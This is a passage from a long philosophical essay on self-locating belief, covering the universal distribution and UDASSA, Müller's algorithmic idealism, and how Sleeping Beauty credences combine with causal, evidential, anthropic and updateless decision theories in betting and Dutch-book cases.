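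Another argument for the universal distribution is that it isn't dogmatic. Its locators include rules like SSA and SIA, so neither gets all the weight. But a person can get much the same benefit by dividing her credence between SSA and SIA directly. She would still need to decide what to do about infinite worlds, where both rules fail, but she wouldn't need to guess program lengths.

### Dropping the world program

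One proposal drops the separate world program, which avoids the question of where the world ends and the locator begins. The machine always runs the same program, which executes every possible program a little at a time, so every world a computer can simulate appears somewhere in the run. All uncertainty is then about location. When an occupant of the ten rooms asks how the coin landed, she is asking which part of the run contains her.

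By itself, this changes little. The locator now has to find the part of the run that simulates her world, and the obvious way is to specify the program for that world, which takes b(w) bits. Finding her there takes another b(i) bits. The total is the same as before, apart from a constant for the fixed program.

The proposal makes more difference if the locator counts the machine's steps. Suppose the program for a world takes 500 bits, but the machine needs 2^900 steps to reach a particular person in it. Writing down the step number takes about 900 bits, unless the number has a pattern that allows a shorter description. People in worlds that are slow to simulate would then have less weight, even if their worlds were simple. The proposal leaves open whether a person should count for more because she appears early in the run or because the steps at which she appears have a short description.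 These two criteria can give her different weights, since a very late step may have a very simple number.

It also leaves open what the locator should output. Suppose somebody says "I'm from" and I try to predict the next word. "Nuuk" is shorter than "California", so a program that outputs only the word may well be simpler for "Nuuk". But I expect to hear "California" far more often. To get this right, we have to compare programs that output the whole experience of someone hearing each word, not just the word.

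## Predicting the next experience without first assuming a world

To predict which word she will hear next, a person needs a probability for each way her experience might continue. UDASSA doesn't provide these probabilities because it weighs every observer-moment separately. It gives the probability that she is a given moment, but not the probability that a given moment will follow her current one. Dai showed this with an example. A machine copies a person at time 0 and copies the copy at time 1, so by time 2 three people remember being her. Before any copying happens, how likely is it that she will be the original at time 2?

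### Absolute and step-by-step weights

If the three people's moments at time 2 have equal weight, her chance of being the original is 1/3. But she might instead reason one step at a time: she has a 1/2 chance of remaining the original at the first copying, and the second copying doesn't involve the original, so her chance stays at 1/2 and the other two people get 1/4 each. If the machine kept copying the newest copy until there were ten copies, equal weighting would give 1/11 and reasoning one step at a time would still give 1/2.

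We can't get from one answer to the other by linking the moments together. Just before time 1 there are two people, each with an absolute weight of 1/2. The original is certain to be the original at time 2 and nothing happens to her in between, yet her weight falls to 1/3. To reach 1/3 by steps, we would have to give her only 1/3 from the start, because of a copying that hasn't happened yet.

The weights that the universal distribution gives the three people depend on how the locator finds them. If it uses positions in space, all three are about equally easy to find. If it starts with the person before time 0 and follows her through each copying, it needs one bit for the original and two for each of the others, which gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These are only the weights of three moments, and UDASSA doesn't imply that she will become one of them. Dai describes a "pure" version in which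 there is no such thing as remaining oneself or becoming one's copy, and people make choices using only the weights of moments. This version is consistent, but it gives up on the question most people facing the machine would ask, which is what they will experience next.

### Two postulates

In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) treats the question of what an observer will experience next as fundamental. He starts with her present state and seeks the probabilities of her next one, without assuming an external world. He now calls this approach algorithmic idealism.

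Müller (2026) sets out the current version in *Algorithmic Idealism*, which opens with a dying patient. A company will scan the patient's brain, destroying the body, and then simulate the patient on a computer. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that there is a human being here now and there will be a computer running a simulation later, and there is nothing more to know. Asking the simulated patient wouldn't help, because the answer would be yes whether or not the original patient had woken up in the simulation.

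Adlam would say that neither physics nor rationality settles such a question. Müller agrees about physics, but thinks it absurd that nothing can be said about the result of an experiment that somebody can actually undergo. He therefore proposes two postulates:

1. At any moment, an observer is a "self state", which is an abstract pattern of information. Everything there is to say about her at that moment, including what we can infer about her past and future, depends only on this pattern.
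2. An observer in state x will be in another state y next. The chance of each y is the probability that a universal method of induction would give it, if we supplied the method with a complete description of x.

A self state includes all of an observer's memories and current observations, whether or not she is conscious of them. The second postulate treats induction as the law that determines what happens, whereas we normally use induction to guess what the world will do, and our guesses may be wrong. In Müller's example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

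Under the first postulate, a person with several copies is the pattern they all share, not any one of them. An occupant of the ten rooms can therefore ask what number she will see when she looks at the door, but not which room she is in.

### The probability of the next state

The postulates allow several mathematical versions. The only one worked out so far is the bit model, in which a self state is a finite string of bits that grows by one bit at a time. Let M(x) be the probability that a universal machine, given random input, prints an output that begins with x. Unlike with m, the machine doesn't have to stop after printing x. The probability that y comes next is then

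M(y | x) = M(xy) / M(x).

If x is a string of n ones, the probability that the next bit is a zero is roughly 1/n for most values of n. A pattern that has lasted a long time will therefore probably last a little longer. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities that the next bit is a zero or a one add up to less than 1, and Müller rescales them.

This formula makes the weights consistent over time. Any output that begins with xy also begins with x, so M(xy) can't be larger than M(x), and the probability of two steps is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The distribution m doesn't have this property. A string of 10¹⁰⁰ ones has more weight under m than most of the shorter strings it begins with, because its length is easier to describe and its program is therefore much shorter.

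### When copies count equally

Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, compare this formula with Elga's principle of indifference, which gives every copy the same probability. They suggest that a woman in state x who is about to be copied could give each copy a probability proportional to M(y | x), where y is what that copy will observe.

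The two rules roughly agree if the copies' observations are equally long and unrelated to x. Suppose two copies wake in separate rooms, each with a different string of 1,000 random bits written on the wall. The shortest way to produce either string is to list it, so M(y | x) is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for both.

But if one of the walls shows 1,000 zeros, a program might need only 20 bits to produce them, and the formula would make that copy about 2⁹⁸⁰ times as likely as the other. Most of this advantage would disappear if the woman had memorised the other wall's random pattern beforehand, because a program could then copy it from x. It is hard to believe that reading a list of digits the night before could affect which room she is likely to wake up in. Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about room numbers.

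Equal weighting fails for an endless row of identical copies, and it also has trouble with similar ones. Müller imagines an endless series in which each copy differs very slightly from the one before, so later copies resemble the original less and less. Anyone counting copies has to decide where in the series to stop, which isn't necessary when using M(y | x).

The formula doesn't clearly answer Dai's question. Suppose everyone sees 1,000 new random bits after each copying. By time 2, each of the three people has seen 2,000 bits, so M(y | x) is about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for each. The original gets 1/3 if we turn these weights into probabilities once, at the end, but 1/2 if we do it after each copying. In algorithmic idealism we do neither, because 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ is already the chance of that experience. Almost all the remaining probability belongs to bit strings that none of the three people sees, and the postulates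 don't require the original to become someone the machine has made.

### Why there seems to be a world

A theory that doesn't assume a world has to explain why there appears to be one. Part of the explanation is the long-run success of Solomonoff induction. If a computable random process μ produces an observer's bits, the predictions of M almost surely converge to those of μ. So if the probabilities that physics assigns to experimental results are computable, algorithmic idealism will agree with physics in the long run.

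This assumes there is a process such as μ. Müller also has a result in the other direction, which assumes only that each bit appears with the probability M gives it. For any computable process μ, the predictions of M and μ then converge with probability at least

2^(−K(μ)),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. Suppose an observer's bits happen to look like typical output of some simple process. M then gives a high probability to more output of the same kind, and since M is the law, she will probably get it. From then on we can describe her as if she were part of a computation that generates μ. This computation has a simple starting point and fixed rules, and contains much besides her. Müller identifies it with what we call the external world. It is an approximate description, which works as long as her state contains enough evidence of that world.

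The program for μ must specify her place in the world as well as its laws, so it still needs a locator. The theorem is also weaker than the claim that observers typically find themselves in simple worlds. A world with a 500-bit program gets a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and these lower bounds add up to less than 1 over all worlds. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't rule out observers who never settle into any simple world.

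Other people raise a further problem, because each person's future depends on her own state. Suppose Alice watches Bob. If his state contains enough information about their shared world, induction from it gives the same probabilities as that world's laws, and what happens to him will match what Alice sees. If it contains too little, what happens to him can differ from what she sees. When they differ, the Bob she sees is what Müller calls a probabilistic changeling, a being whose future in her world is very unlikely from its own point of view.

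### Boltzmann brains

Suppose an ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain are both in state x. In a few minutes, the ordinary brain will see the usual night sky, and the Boltzmann brain, if it still exists, will see hot radiation. The chances for someone in state x can't match both. By the second postulate, they match whatever induction predicts from x, which records years of orderly life on a planet. Müller concludes that someone in state x should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are, because the number of copies doesn't appear in the formula. UDASSA may reach a similar verdict by making Boltzmann brains hard to locate, but Müller's argument doesn't involve locating observers.

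Jones and Müller explain that M(y | x) is small because the radiation would have nothing to do with her memories. This can't be the whole reason, since future coin tosses also have nothing to do with her memories, and she should still expect to see some sequence of heads and tails. Each particular pattern of noise is very unlikely, but there are so many patterns that together they might be likely. The string of ones suggests a better reason. A program that switches from order to noise at this very moment has to specify the moment, so all such programs together have little weight if the orderly record is long.

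Some cosmologists reject any theory that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains, because we would then probably be Boltzmann brains and evidently are not. Jones and Müller point out that this argument also assumes that if 99% of my copies are Boltzmann brains, I should be 99% confident that I will soon see what a Boltzmann brain sees. This assumption doesn't follow from physics, and someone who uses M(y | x) instead has no reason to reject the theory. Jones and Müller present this formula as one alternative to counting copies and don't claim to have shown that it is correct.

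Müller applies the same reasoning to the argument that we probably live in a simulation. Even if most minds like ours are simulated, we shouldn't expect the Moon to turn into the face of a laughing creature who says it created us.

### Switching off a simulation

Suppose you simulate a simple world on your computer and never interfere with it. The state of one inhabitant, Charlie, contains enough evidence for induction to identify her world. In Müller's theory, the chances of what she experiences next depend only on that state, so they are the same whether or not your computer is running. He compares such a simulation to a movie rather than a zoo. He holds that starting it didn't create Charlie, and that if you switch it off, you can no longer watch her but she will go on experiencing her world.

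Interfering with the simulation would have a stranger effect. Müller imagines putting a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. The Charlie on your screen will be astonished. But nothing in her state made the rabbit likely, so Charlie herself will probably continue in a world without it, and the figure you are now watching is a substitute who has her memories and is conscious if Charlie was. The conclusion about switching off therefore applies to isolated simulations. If information from outside gets in, the answer depends on how much.

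Müller advises the dying patient to be hopeful, but this advice is not an endorsement of the company. The patient is more likely to experience a simple simulated world next than an elaborate paradise designed for them, and the simulated world exists mathematically whether or not anyone runs the program.

These conclusions depend heavily on the second postulate, that there is always a next state. In the bit model every string can be extended, so nobody's experience ever ends, simulated or not. Someone who believes that a mind stops when its physical process stops will reject this postulate, and Charlie's case gives them no independent reason to accept it.

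### What a critic can refuse

Müller argues that if algorithmic idealism succeeds in experiments whose results everyone can check, we have reason to trust it about those that only the subject can check. But ordinary physics makes the same laboratory predictions, whether combined with equal weighting of copies or with the view that the patient dies, so we can't use laboratory results to decide among the three. The better argument for algorithmic idealism is that it might explain why the laws of physics are simple, which the other views take for granted.

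The choice of machine is a more serious problem, as it was for UDASSA. Müller accepts that the choice can give the next bit almost any probability between 0 and 1. He therefore counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine, and he compares this to the way quantum theory gave up certainty about individual results. The convergence theorems meet this standard because they concern the long run. His theory can't settle whether the answer to Dai's question is 1/2 or 1/3, because these differ by a factor of only 1.5 and changing the machine can easily make a larger difference. It therefore gives no definite probability for one of the simplest cases of copying.

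A critic can also object that Müller doesn't settle what belongs in x, since he leaves open how finely to scan a brain and where its boundary is. He compares the choice of encoding to a choice of coordinates, which makes no difference to the predictions. That is a good answer if two encodings contain the same information, but not if one contains less. As with UDASSA, the case against expecting a Boltzmann brain's experiences is much weaker if x contains only what a person is aware of at one moment.

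Finally, the bit model cannot represent forgetting, because each state contains all the earlier ones. Müller calls its postulates "deficient" for this reason, and expects them to work only when people remember most of their past. Sleeping Beauty's drug erases a whole waking, so the model doesn't cover her case. In a version with forgetting, someone who lost most of her memories might leave one world and eventually find herself in another. Müller is still looking for a version that allows forgetting and keeps the theorems, and makes no definite claims about what happens when we die until he has one.

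## How beliefs about location turn into choices

Müller's model does not cover Sleeping Beauty, but she still has to act when she wakes up. We can't settle the dispute between halfers and thirders just by offering her a bet and working out whose credence earns more, because her credence alone doesn't fix the price she should pay. Whether two people would pay the same price therefore doesn't show whether they agree about the coin.

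### One ticket, four prices

Each time Beauty wakes, she may spend x dollars on a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the coin landed tails. She knows on Sunday that she will get this offer at every waking, and she wants to maximize her expected total winnings. She can't tell the two tails wakings apart, so she expects to make the same decision at both.

If she uses causal decision theory, she considers only the ticket in front of her. Whatever she does at any other waking, this ticket gains her 1 − x after tails and loses her x after heads. Buying it is worth

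P(tails) × (1 − x) − P(heads) × x = P(tails) − x,

so she should pay any price up to her credence in tails. That is 2/3 for a thirder and 1/2 for a halfer.

If she uses evidential decision theory, buying now is evidence that she also buys at the other waking, if there is one. She therefore counts two tickets after tails and one after heads:

P(tails) × 2(1 − x) − P(heads) × x.

A halfer's expected gain is 1 − 3x/2, which is positive at any price x below 2/3. A thirder's is 4/3 − 5x/3, which is positive at any price below 4/5.

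On Sunday, halfers and thirders agree that tails has a probability of 1/2. A policy of buying at every waking then has an expected gain of

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so the best policy is to buy at any price below 2/3.

| Beauty's approach | Highest price | Average result at 60 cents | Average result at 75 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder, causal | 2/3 | gains 10 cents | does not buy |
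| Halfer, causal | 1/2 | does not buy | does not buy |
| Halfer, evidential | 2/3 | gains 10 cents | does not buy |
| Thirder, evidential | 4/5 | gains 10 cents | loses 12.5 cents |

The evidential thirder loses money because she counts the second waking twice. Her credence in tails is already higher because tails brings two wakings, and she then doubles the winnings after tails for the same reason. When the bet costs 75 cents, she expects to gain about 8 cents but loses an average of 12.5 cents per run of the experiment. If tails brought ten wakings, she would pay up to 100/101 of a dollar, although the best policy is to pay no more than 10/11.

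A chapter of Briggs's *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), which became an article in 2010, gives the general formulas from which these prices follow. Briggs credits Frank Arntzenius with noticing that a halfer who uses evidential decision theory will not bet at odds that match her credence. We therefore can't infer Beauty's credence from her bets, because someone who pays 2/3 may be a thirder who uses causal decision theory or a halfer who uses evidential decision theory.

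### Guaranteed losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one at a time, even though together they are certain to lose her money. Christopher Hitchcock designed one against halfers. In a version with round numbers, Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that loses $13 if the coin lands heads and wins $16 if it lands tails. At each waking, she takes another that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. A causal halfer values this second bet at ½ × 11 − ½ × 9 = $1, so she accepts it. She ends up losing $2 whether the coin lands heads (11 − 13) or tails (16 − 9 − 9, because she wakes and bets twice).

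An evidential halfer turns down the second bet because she expects to lose $18 after tails, not $9. Briggs built a different Dutch book for the evidential thirder. The Sunday bet pays $17 after heads and costs $14 after tails, and the waking bet costs $19 after heads and pays $6 after tails. The evidential thirder counts the $6 twice and values the waking bet at ⅔ × 12 − ⅓ × 19, or about $1.67, so she accepts it. She also ends up $2 poorer however the coin lands.

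A fair Dutch book can't depend on hiding the rules from Beauty. Joseph Halpern proposed one against thirders in which the bookie approaches her on Sunday and again on Monday. But if she knows that his second visit is always on Monday, she can infer the day from his arrival, and she will refuse the bet. Hitchcock avoids this by having the bookie take the same drug and sleep and wake when she does, so that he makes the same offer at every waking.

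Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for Beauty's situation. Someone more confident in causal decision theory could use the same reasoning to reject the halfer position instead. We can use the bets to work out which combinations of credence and decision theory lose money, but not to decide whether to give up the credence or the decision theory.

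The bets also depend on her caring about her average winnings in dollars. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), Beauty instead maximises the growth rate of her wealth. Her strategy on Sunday then matches her strategy on waking, and no Dutch book works against her.

### When one choice affects another

The causal thirder's success with the ticket is an instance of a general result. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves that she always maximises her expected total in what he calls additive games. In these games, her choice at one waking affects neither the number of later wakings nor what she knows at them, and each choice adds its own amount to her total.

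The proof relies on a thirder giving each waking a credence proportional to the prior probability of the world that contains it. Adding up expected gains over wakings therefore ranks acts the same way as adding them up over worlds. For the ticket, her expected gain of 2/3 − x is two thirds of the 1 − 3x/2 she expected on Sunday, because there are one and a half wakings on average. A halfer divides her credence in tails between the two wakings, which gives each of them too little weight.

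The evidential halfer does as well as the causal thirder with the ticket, but not in every additive game. Conitzer imagines a coin that is equally likely to land heads, tails or on its edge. Beauty wakes once in a red room after heads, once in a blue room after tails, and once in each room after an edge. At each awakening, Left pays 3 only if the coin landed heads or tails, and Right pays 2 only if it landed on its edge. Always choosing Left has an expected payoff of ⅔ × 3 = 2, while always choosing Right has an expected payoff of ⅓ × 4 = 4/3.

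In the red room, Beauty rules out tails and gives heads and an edge a credence of 1/2 each. She faces the same problem in the blue room, so choosing Right now is strong evidence that she would choose it there too. As an evidential decision theorist, she values Right at ½ × 4 = 2 and Left at ½ × 3 = 1.5, so she picks Right in both rooms. She is double counting again, because she counts both payoffs from an edge in the red room and again in the blue room. Conitzer (2017) presents a sure loss for evidential decision theorists in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. Briggs's proof that evidential halfers are safe covers only wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, so it leaves out the evidence that a choice in one room gives about a choice in another.

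Causal decision theory can lead an agent to a lower payoff when her choices interact. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings, there is no coin and Beauty wakes three times, pressing Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she always presses Left, $300 if she presses Right once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it every time. Suppose she thinks she presses the same button at the other two wakings. If that button is Left, pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right now raises her total from nothing to $100. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have paid $200.

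If Beauty has a randomising device, her best policy is to press Right with a probability of about 0.146, which pays about $221 on average. If she believes that she follows this policy at the other wakings, Left and Right have equal value for her now, so she has no reason to depart from it. But if she believes that she always presses Right at the other wakings, she has no reason to depart from that policy either, although it pays less than half as much.

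This illustrates a result of Piccione and Rubinstein, whose *Decisions and Imperfect Recall* began much of the work on forgetful players. In games where copies are the only complication, the policy that is best beforehand is always compatible with causal decision theory and thirder credences, but a causal thirder won't necessarily find it. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the policies stable for her are those that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, which a policy can meet while still being far from the best.

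### Adjusting the beliefs to fit the policy

Some philosophers have used the same result to argue that causal decision theorists can have reason to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that you will also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the closed box. But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating you, and you might be the simulation. If your credence that you are the simulation is 1/2, taking only the closed box is worth ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both.

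The choice between halfing and thirding matters if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 75% of the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, model this predictor as tossing a coin. After heads, it fills the closed box at random. After tails, it simulates you and fills the closed box only if the simulation takes that box alone. As in Sleeping Beauty, you choose once after heads and twice after tails, here once in the simulation and once in reality. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3.

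Either credence is enough to justify taking one box when the open box contains $1,000. If it contains $400,000 instead, then before the prediction a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $650,000. A causal thirder also takes one box, since ⅓ × $1,000,000 is more than ⅔ × $400,000, but a causal halfer takes both, since ¼ × $1,000,000 is less than ¾ × $400,000.

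Cooper and colleagues extend the method to cases where one agent's behaviour depends on another's in more complicated ways. In one, a prisoner's twin will choose twice, with a drug in between, and the prisoner thinks the twin's behaviour depends on her own through a cubic formula. She can model the twin as running three simulations of her at each waking, and she then assigns a probability of only 1/7 to being the real prisoner. The method can fail when a small change in the agent's policy can make the other agent's behaviour jump. In some such cases, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make causal decision theory compatible with the best policy.

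The 1/7 is also hard to treat as an ordinary belief. Nobody has to think the twin is really running simulations, and the main argument for the number is that it makes causal decision theory give the desired answer. If we already know which policy we want, we could adopt it directly.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes this more direct route. He uses only the ordinary probability of the coin toss, what the agents want, and the fact that identical agents in identical situations decide alike. He then relies on three principles:

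1. An agent can commit her future self to a decision, unless that self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different.
2. If two problems have identical agents with the same options, consequences and probabilities, the agents should choose the same way in both, however they came to be there.
3. If two situations allow the same joint decisions and each joint decision has the same value for each agent, the agents should choose the same way in both.

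Armstrong applies them to Beauty's ticket. If she wants to maximise the total welfare of everyone who buys one, then on Sunday she values a policy of buying at 1 − 3x/2, as before, and commits to paying up to 2/3. If she cares instead about the average welfare of those who wake, the two tickets after tails are together worth only 1 − x, so the policy is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x, and she pays up to 1/2. A causal thirder and a causal halfer would pay these same prices, but Armstrong's agents agree about the coin and differ in how they combine people's welfare.

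This also gives a practical meaning to the reference class in SSA. Suppose the average includes N other people who exist however the coin lands and buy no tickets. The highest acceptable price becomes

2(1 + N) / (4 + 3N).

Under SSA, the credence in tails is 1/2 when the reference class contains no other observers, about 0.65 when it contains 10 others, and close to 2/3 when it contains many. An agent who maximizes average welfare bets as if it had the same credence, provided the average includes the same number of other people. Choosing whom to include in an average is a familiar problem in ethics, and it is easier to understand than the question of which observers I am "drawn from".

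Selfishness is more complicated than either kind of altruism. Suppose heads creates either Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. The two have identical minds. Armstrong distinguishes a selfish agent who cares only about a particular body from one who cares about whoever has her mind. After tails, the second agent still cares about only one of the two people.

| Outcome, if everyone buys | Probability | Value to Beauty, physically selfish | Value to Beauty, psychologically selfish |
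|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

Buying is worth ½ − ¾x to the physically selfish agent, who pays up to 2/3, and ½ − x to the psychologically selfish agent, who pays up to 1/2. The difference comes from the second row. A physically selfish agent thinks she might not have existed even though somebody exactly like her did, and defenders of SIA say the same about themselves. The old metaphysical disagreement remains, but it is now about what the agent values.

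A causal decision theorist can object to the third principle, because it lets each agent treat the other's decision as tied to hers. Armstrong answers that even causal decision theorists would want other people, and their own future copies, to follow it. That is a good reason to build agents who follow the principle, but a weaker reason for someone already in the room to follow it, since doing so won't cause anyone else to.

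Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings for agents who are not identical. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who both believe that they will choose alike will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because two agents who hold it will both defect. An anthropic decision theorist accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and maximises expected utility assuming that the linking holds.

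### Two paradoxes as questions of value

Armstrong applies the theory to a presumptuous philosopher who has no copies in a smaller universe and is one of a trillion trillion copies in a larger one. The two universes are equally likely before he considers his own existence. If he cares about total welfare, he will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if it is real, a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet and he values all their winnings. He can do this without claiming to know more about physics than the physicists do. If he is selfish, Armstrong holds, he ignores the other winners and bets at even odds.

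The second verdict fits only a psychologically selfish philosopher. A physically selfish one gives no value to worlds where he doesn't exist. If each possible philosopher is equally likely to be the only one in the smaller universe, he is a trillion trillion times more likely to exist in the larger one. By the reasoning in the table, he should take the extreme odds even though he cares only about himself, so he bets as if he had the knowledge that the philosopher in the original paradox seemed to have.

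For the Doomsday argument, Armstrong compares two coupons. One pays a pound if humanity survives, and the other pays a pound if an unrelated event of equal probability occurs. Suppose each event has probability 1/2, and 200 trillion people will ever live if humanity survives but only 200 billion if it doesn't. Someone who maximises total welfare has no preference between the coupons. Someone who maximises average welfare values the coupon on the unrelated event 500.5 times as highly as the survival coupon, because it may pay out in the world with fewer people, where a pound raises the average more.

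An agent who uses SSA and only wants the pound also prefers that coupon by a factor of 500.5, since she gives survival a probability of 1/1001. The average utilitarian behaves as if doom were near, but she doesn't have to believe that it is. Armstrong calls this a quirk of her values and doesn't see it as a reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants. This explains one kind of bet very well, but it doesn't answer someone who just wants to know whether humanity will survive.

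### Choosing an output for every copy

Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, which Dai adopted in place of UDASSA. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai models an agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and returns an output. The world is a program that may run S at several points. Choosing an output for X fixes what S returns at every point where the world runs it on X, so the agent picks the output that gives the best result over the whole program. If it doesn't know which program the world is, it uses a prior over programs and maximises expected utility.

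Suppose the agent's preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the others. We can then write

value of a policy = Σ P(w) × U(w, policy), summed over the possible worlds w,

where P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, policy) is the value of everything that happens in w if every copy follows the policy.

The formula contains no probability that the agent is a particular copy. In the ten-room case, it does not include q₁ to q₁₀ or h, the credence in heads on waking, but it still uses the prior of 1/2 for heads. The agent also has to know how the ten people's choices are connected and decide how to combine what happens to them.

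Suppose each occupant can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if she is in room 1. This looks like a bet that she can't price without a credence about her location. But after heads, one person pays x and wins a dollar, and after tails, ten people pay x and one of them wins. If the agent adds up their money, the policy of buying is worth

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (1 − 10x) = 1 − 11x/2,

so she should pay up to 2/11. SIA also gives a probability of 2/11 to being in room 1. If she takes the average instead, the highest price is 11/20, which is the probability under SSA. An agent who cared more about the people in some rooms than in others, perhaps in proportion to their universal weights, would pay something else.

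The agent also does not need a separate step to update on ordinary evidence. Dai gives the example of an algorithm that predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and scores higher the more probability it gives to the right colour. Its best policy is to give red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after seeing one red ball, which matches Bayes' rule. The algorithm never receives the input "red" in worlds where the first ball was white, so its answer to that input does not affect those worlds, and it can ignore them when choosing that answer.

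The two methods recommend different choices when an answer affects what happens in a world that the evidence rules out. In Dai's other example, a predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it thinks you would have paid after heads. Once you see heads, paying only costs you $100. But before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. Someone who finds this absurd can still choose a single policy for all her copies within one experiment, but she needs a reason not to extend that method to worlds her evidence rules out.

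Dai leaves two large problems open. The agent has to estimate the results of computations it can't finish, and it has to translate its preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. The first problem affects copies directly. A program that always gives the same output as S counts as a copy here even if its code is different, and other programs may agree with S only on some inputs. If the agent can't recognise these relations, it doesn't know how many tickets it is buying.

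### The question about belief

Beauty may want to know how likely it is that the coin landed heads even if nobody offers her a bet, and philosophers still argue about this without mentioning decisions. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) supposes that Beauty dreams before she wakes, and that her credence in heads during the dream is 1/2. When she learns that the researchers have woken her today, her credence should fall below 1/2, because being woken today was more likely if the coin landed tails. If the argument works, it gives her a reason to be less confident of heads whatever she plans to do.

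Conitzer shows that a clearly mistaken credence can earn more than the correct one, so higher earnings don't make a credence rational. He adds a biased coin to Three Awakenings. If it lands heads, which has probability 0.99, the original payoffs apply. If it lands tails, Beauty gets $100 for each press of Left and nothing for Right. She wakes three times in either case, so her credence in heads should be 0.99. With that credence, a causal decision theorist who thinks she acts the same way at both other wakings always presses Right and expects to earn $99. If she somehow becomes 99% sure of tails, she always presses Left and expects to earn $201.

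An updateless agent also presses Left in this game, without needing the mistaken belief. This is a strong argument for choosing by policy, but it supports the complaint about belief, because we can't infer the right credence from the right policy.

Armstrong replies that the question about credence is ambiguous, since we can count either trials or wakings and neither seems privileged. Briggs finds the same ambiguity when we measure how far a credence is from the truth. Let c be Beauty's credence in heads, and let her error be the square of the difference between c and 1 after heads, or between c and 0 after tails. If we add up the errors at every waking, the expected total is

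½ × (1 − c)² + ½ × 2c²,

which is lowest when c is 1/3. If we average the errors within each experiment, the 2 disappears and the best credence is 1/2. So we can't find the right credence just by telling her to be accurate, because we also have to decide whether an error that she makes twice is twice as bad.

The question still seems to matter in practice for one kind of agent, for reasons unrelated to adding or averaging. Conitzer describes a Beauty who gets her reward immediately, in chocolate, and cares only about the very near future. Suppose she gives up some chocolate now for a ticket that returns chocolate a moment later if the coin landed tails. She doesn't care what happens at other wakings, so causal and evidential decision theory give her the same advice. She should apparently value the ticket at her credence in tails. To value it by policy instead, we would have to say which waking's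 chocolate counts after tails, and Armstrong's two definitions of selfishness would again give 2/3 and 1/2. Choosing between those definitions looks a lot like choosing a credence.

### Agents with no earlier self

The argument from Sunday also depends on Beauty having existed before the toss, when she could have planned for her later wakings. The occupants of the ten rooms had no earlier selves, so none of them has a prior commitment to keep.

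Armstrong's second principle is meant for such cases. He thinks that if Beauty had completely forgotten an earlier self, she would see no point in paying to recover the memories before deciding about the ticket. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the earlier self existed, and the occupants should do what a common ancestor would have wanted. This is persuasive if the occupants share a goal, since the imagined ancestor has the same goal and works out how to achieve it. Selfish occupants do not share a goal. An ancestor who cared equally about all her descendants would want them to maximise their total winnings, but an occupant who cares only about herself may see no reason to follow the wishes of someone who never lived.

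Conitzer raises a similar doubt about Beauty, who did live through Sunday. Once awake, she may no longer want to maximise her winnings as she expected them before the experiment, but to do what is best according to her present beliefs. Her earlier self can regret this, but it isn't clear that she is making a mistake.

A comment on Dai's post suggests that an artificial agent should do whatever its creator would have wanted it to do for each possible input. This gives a programmed agent a starting point, because its creator had beliefs and goals before the agent received any input. It doesn't give the ten people one, because the machine that makes them has no goals.

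A starting point is even harder to find when the uncertainty isn't about a chance event. For a coin, we can at least imagine a planner on the evening before the toss. If the number of people depends on a digit of π that no one has calculated, the digit was never undetermined, and a planner with a fast enough computer would work it out. The occupant can still give "one person" a prior of 1/2 and choose a policy on that basis. But this prior describes her own ignorance now, and she has to decide which of the other things she now knows to leave out of it.

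## Choices on which universal weighting and equal counting disagree

Whether Beauty should pay 1/2 or 2/3 for a ticket on tails depends on how much a second waking counts. Telling the occupants in the ten-room case that the coin landed tails removes this kind of question and leaves them uncertain only about the number on their door. SSA and SIA then both give each room a probability of 1/10. The universal distribution can give the rooms very different probabilities, so an occupant who uses it may accept bets that she would refuse under SSA or SIA.

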